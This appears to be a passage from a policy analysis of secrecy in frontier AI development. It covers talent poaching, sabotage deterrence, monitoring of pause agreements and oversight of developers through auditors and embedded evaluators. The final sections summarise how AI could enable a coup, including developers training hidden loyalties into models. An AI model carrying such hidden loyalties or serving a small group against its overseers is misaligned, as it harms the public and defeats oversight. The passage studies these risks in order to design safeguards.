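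Hiring becomes more attractive for the same reason. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. If only 20 people know the leader's best methods, a rival could offer each of them that sum for a total of $2 billion, much less than the cost of the largest data centres. The rival might need only two of them to accept, although the leader could match the offers.

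Sabotage is a more dangerous option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, physically attack data centres. The paper calls this deterrent "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also described how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

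The threat of attack restrains a leader only if its rivals can tell when it has gone too far. Secrecy makes this harder. Rivals can find a data centre in satellite images and estimate its power use, but neither reveals gains from better methods. A rival that can't see these gains may act too late, or it may attack a project that wasn't dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe in which a state's estimate of how soon its rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does. A very secretive AI leader would give its rivals little evidence for that estimate. Better computer security would also block the quiet forms of sabotage first. A follower that had relied on cyberattacks would then have to choose between doing nothing and using force.

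### Agreements that need openness

A follower could instead seek an agreement to slow down. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes that the United States and China pause development in 2035 and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its chips, and inspectors would count them and audit data centres. Both sides would also make their research transparent, which conflicts with near-total secrecy.

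Gan models a 36-month pause in which each side can secretly resume development. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and undetected cheating is worth 3.2 to the cheater. A country whose cheating is caught in time gets only 1, as in an open race. At the start, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so monitors have 12 months to detect cheating by the follower. A 32 percent chance of detection in that time is enough to deter it, because cheating then also yields 2.5 on average. These values are illustrative.

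As chips accumulate during the pause, the follower's catch-up time shrinks and monitors have to work faster. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If secrecy stopped all leaks of knowledge, the follower would take longer to catch up, and the limit would rise to about 26 months under Gan's equations. But if secrecy also made cheating harder to detect, monitoring would cost more. A 50 percent increase would lower the limit to about 17 months, and if the cost doubled, the two sides couldn't sustain an agreement even at the start.

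Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman stress that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack or overtake it. They find this conflict in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. These cases all concerned arms, but the problem is worse for a training recipe, because an inspector who reads it can take it back to their own side.

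Some checks reveal more about a developer's methods than others. Counting chips and measuring electricity use reveal little. An audit of a training run reveals much more, unless the inspectors report only whether the run stayed within the agreed limits. But chip counts can't detect progress from better methods, so an agreement that relied on them alone would leave a large gap.

Companies that want to slow down together face a similar problem if they learn of each other's progress only when a product appears. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh, suppose the risk is 0.6 percent a month and the companies discount future profits by 2 percent a month. Their formulas imply that mutual restraint can hold only if each company sees the other's progress within about seven months. With a longer delay, a company gains so much by racing unseen that its rival's later response doesn't deter it.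 If the risk is 1 percent a month, the companies have more to lose, and the limit rises to about 40 months.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) treats stopping as irreversible and finds that slow detection can lead both companies to race until disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but when each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop, each may wait for the other to stop first because it would quickly learn that the other had done so.

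### Oversight of a closed developer

A secretive leader could also be dangerous to its own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power. Past attempts have needed soldiers, officials and technical staff, any of whom could refuse. AI systems could replace many of these people and obey whoever controls them. The people running a developer might also build hidden loyalties into models that a government later uses, or keep the best tools for strategy and cyberattack to themselves.

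Near-total secrecy makes each of these easier to hide, because few insiders could report them and outsiders don't know what the models can do. But a developer can keep its methods secure from rivals without hiding them from everyone, by showing them to a few outsiders who have the power to raise an alarm. Security controls that stop one employee from secretly changing a model also protect the public, as long as they apply to the chief executive too.

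An outside auditor checks at intervals whether a company follows its own rules, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can watch development as it happens. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could also help companies slow down together by revealing internal progress before release. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and that OpenAI pledged to do the same. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies signed a White House accord that month covering internal controls and an external auditor.

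| Safeguard | What exists in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | a voluntary accord that six companies have signed | no legal force |
| Embedded evaluators | commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's 11-week study of Anthropic | the company can limit access and redact findings |
| Whistleblower protection | a California law covering certain employees since January 2026 | no help if no insider sees the misconduct |

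Admitting outsiders adds to the risk of a leak, which gives a leader a legitimate reason to admit few of them but could also serve as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. One way to limit the conflict between secrecy and oversight is to let evaluators see everything that bears on how the company uses its models, such as instructions, access records and agents' logs, while letting fewer of them read the training recipes. This would help evaluators detect many abuses, but not hidden loyalties, which a developer could introduce during training. To look for those, evaluators need access to the training data and methods that the leader most wants to protect.
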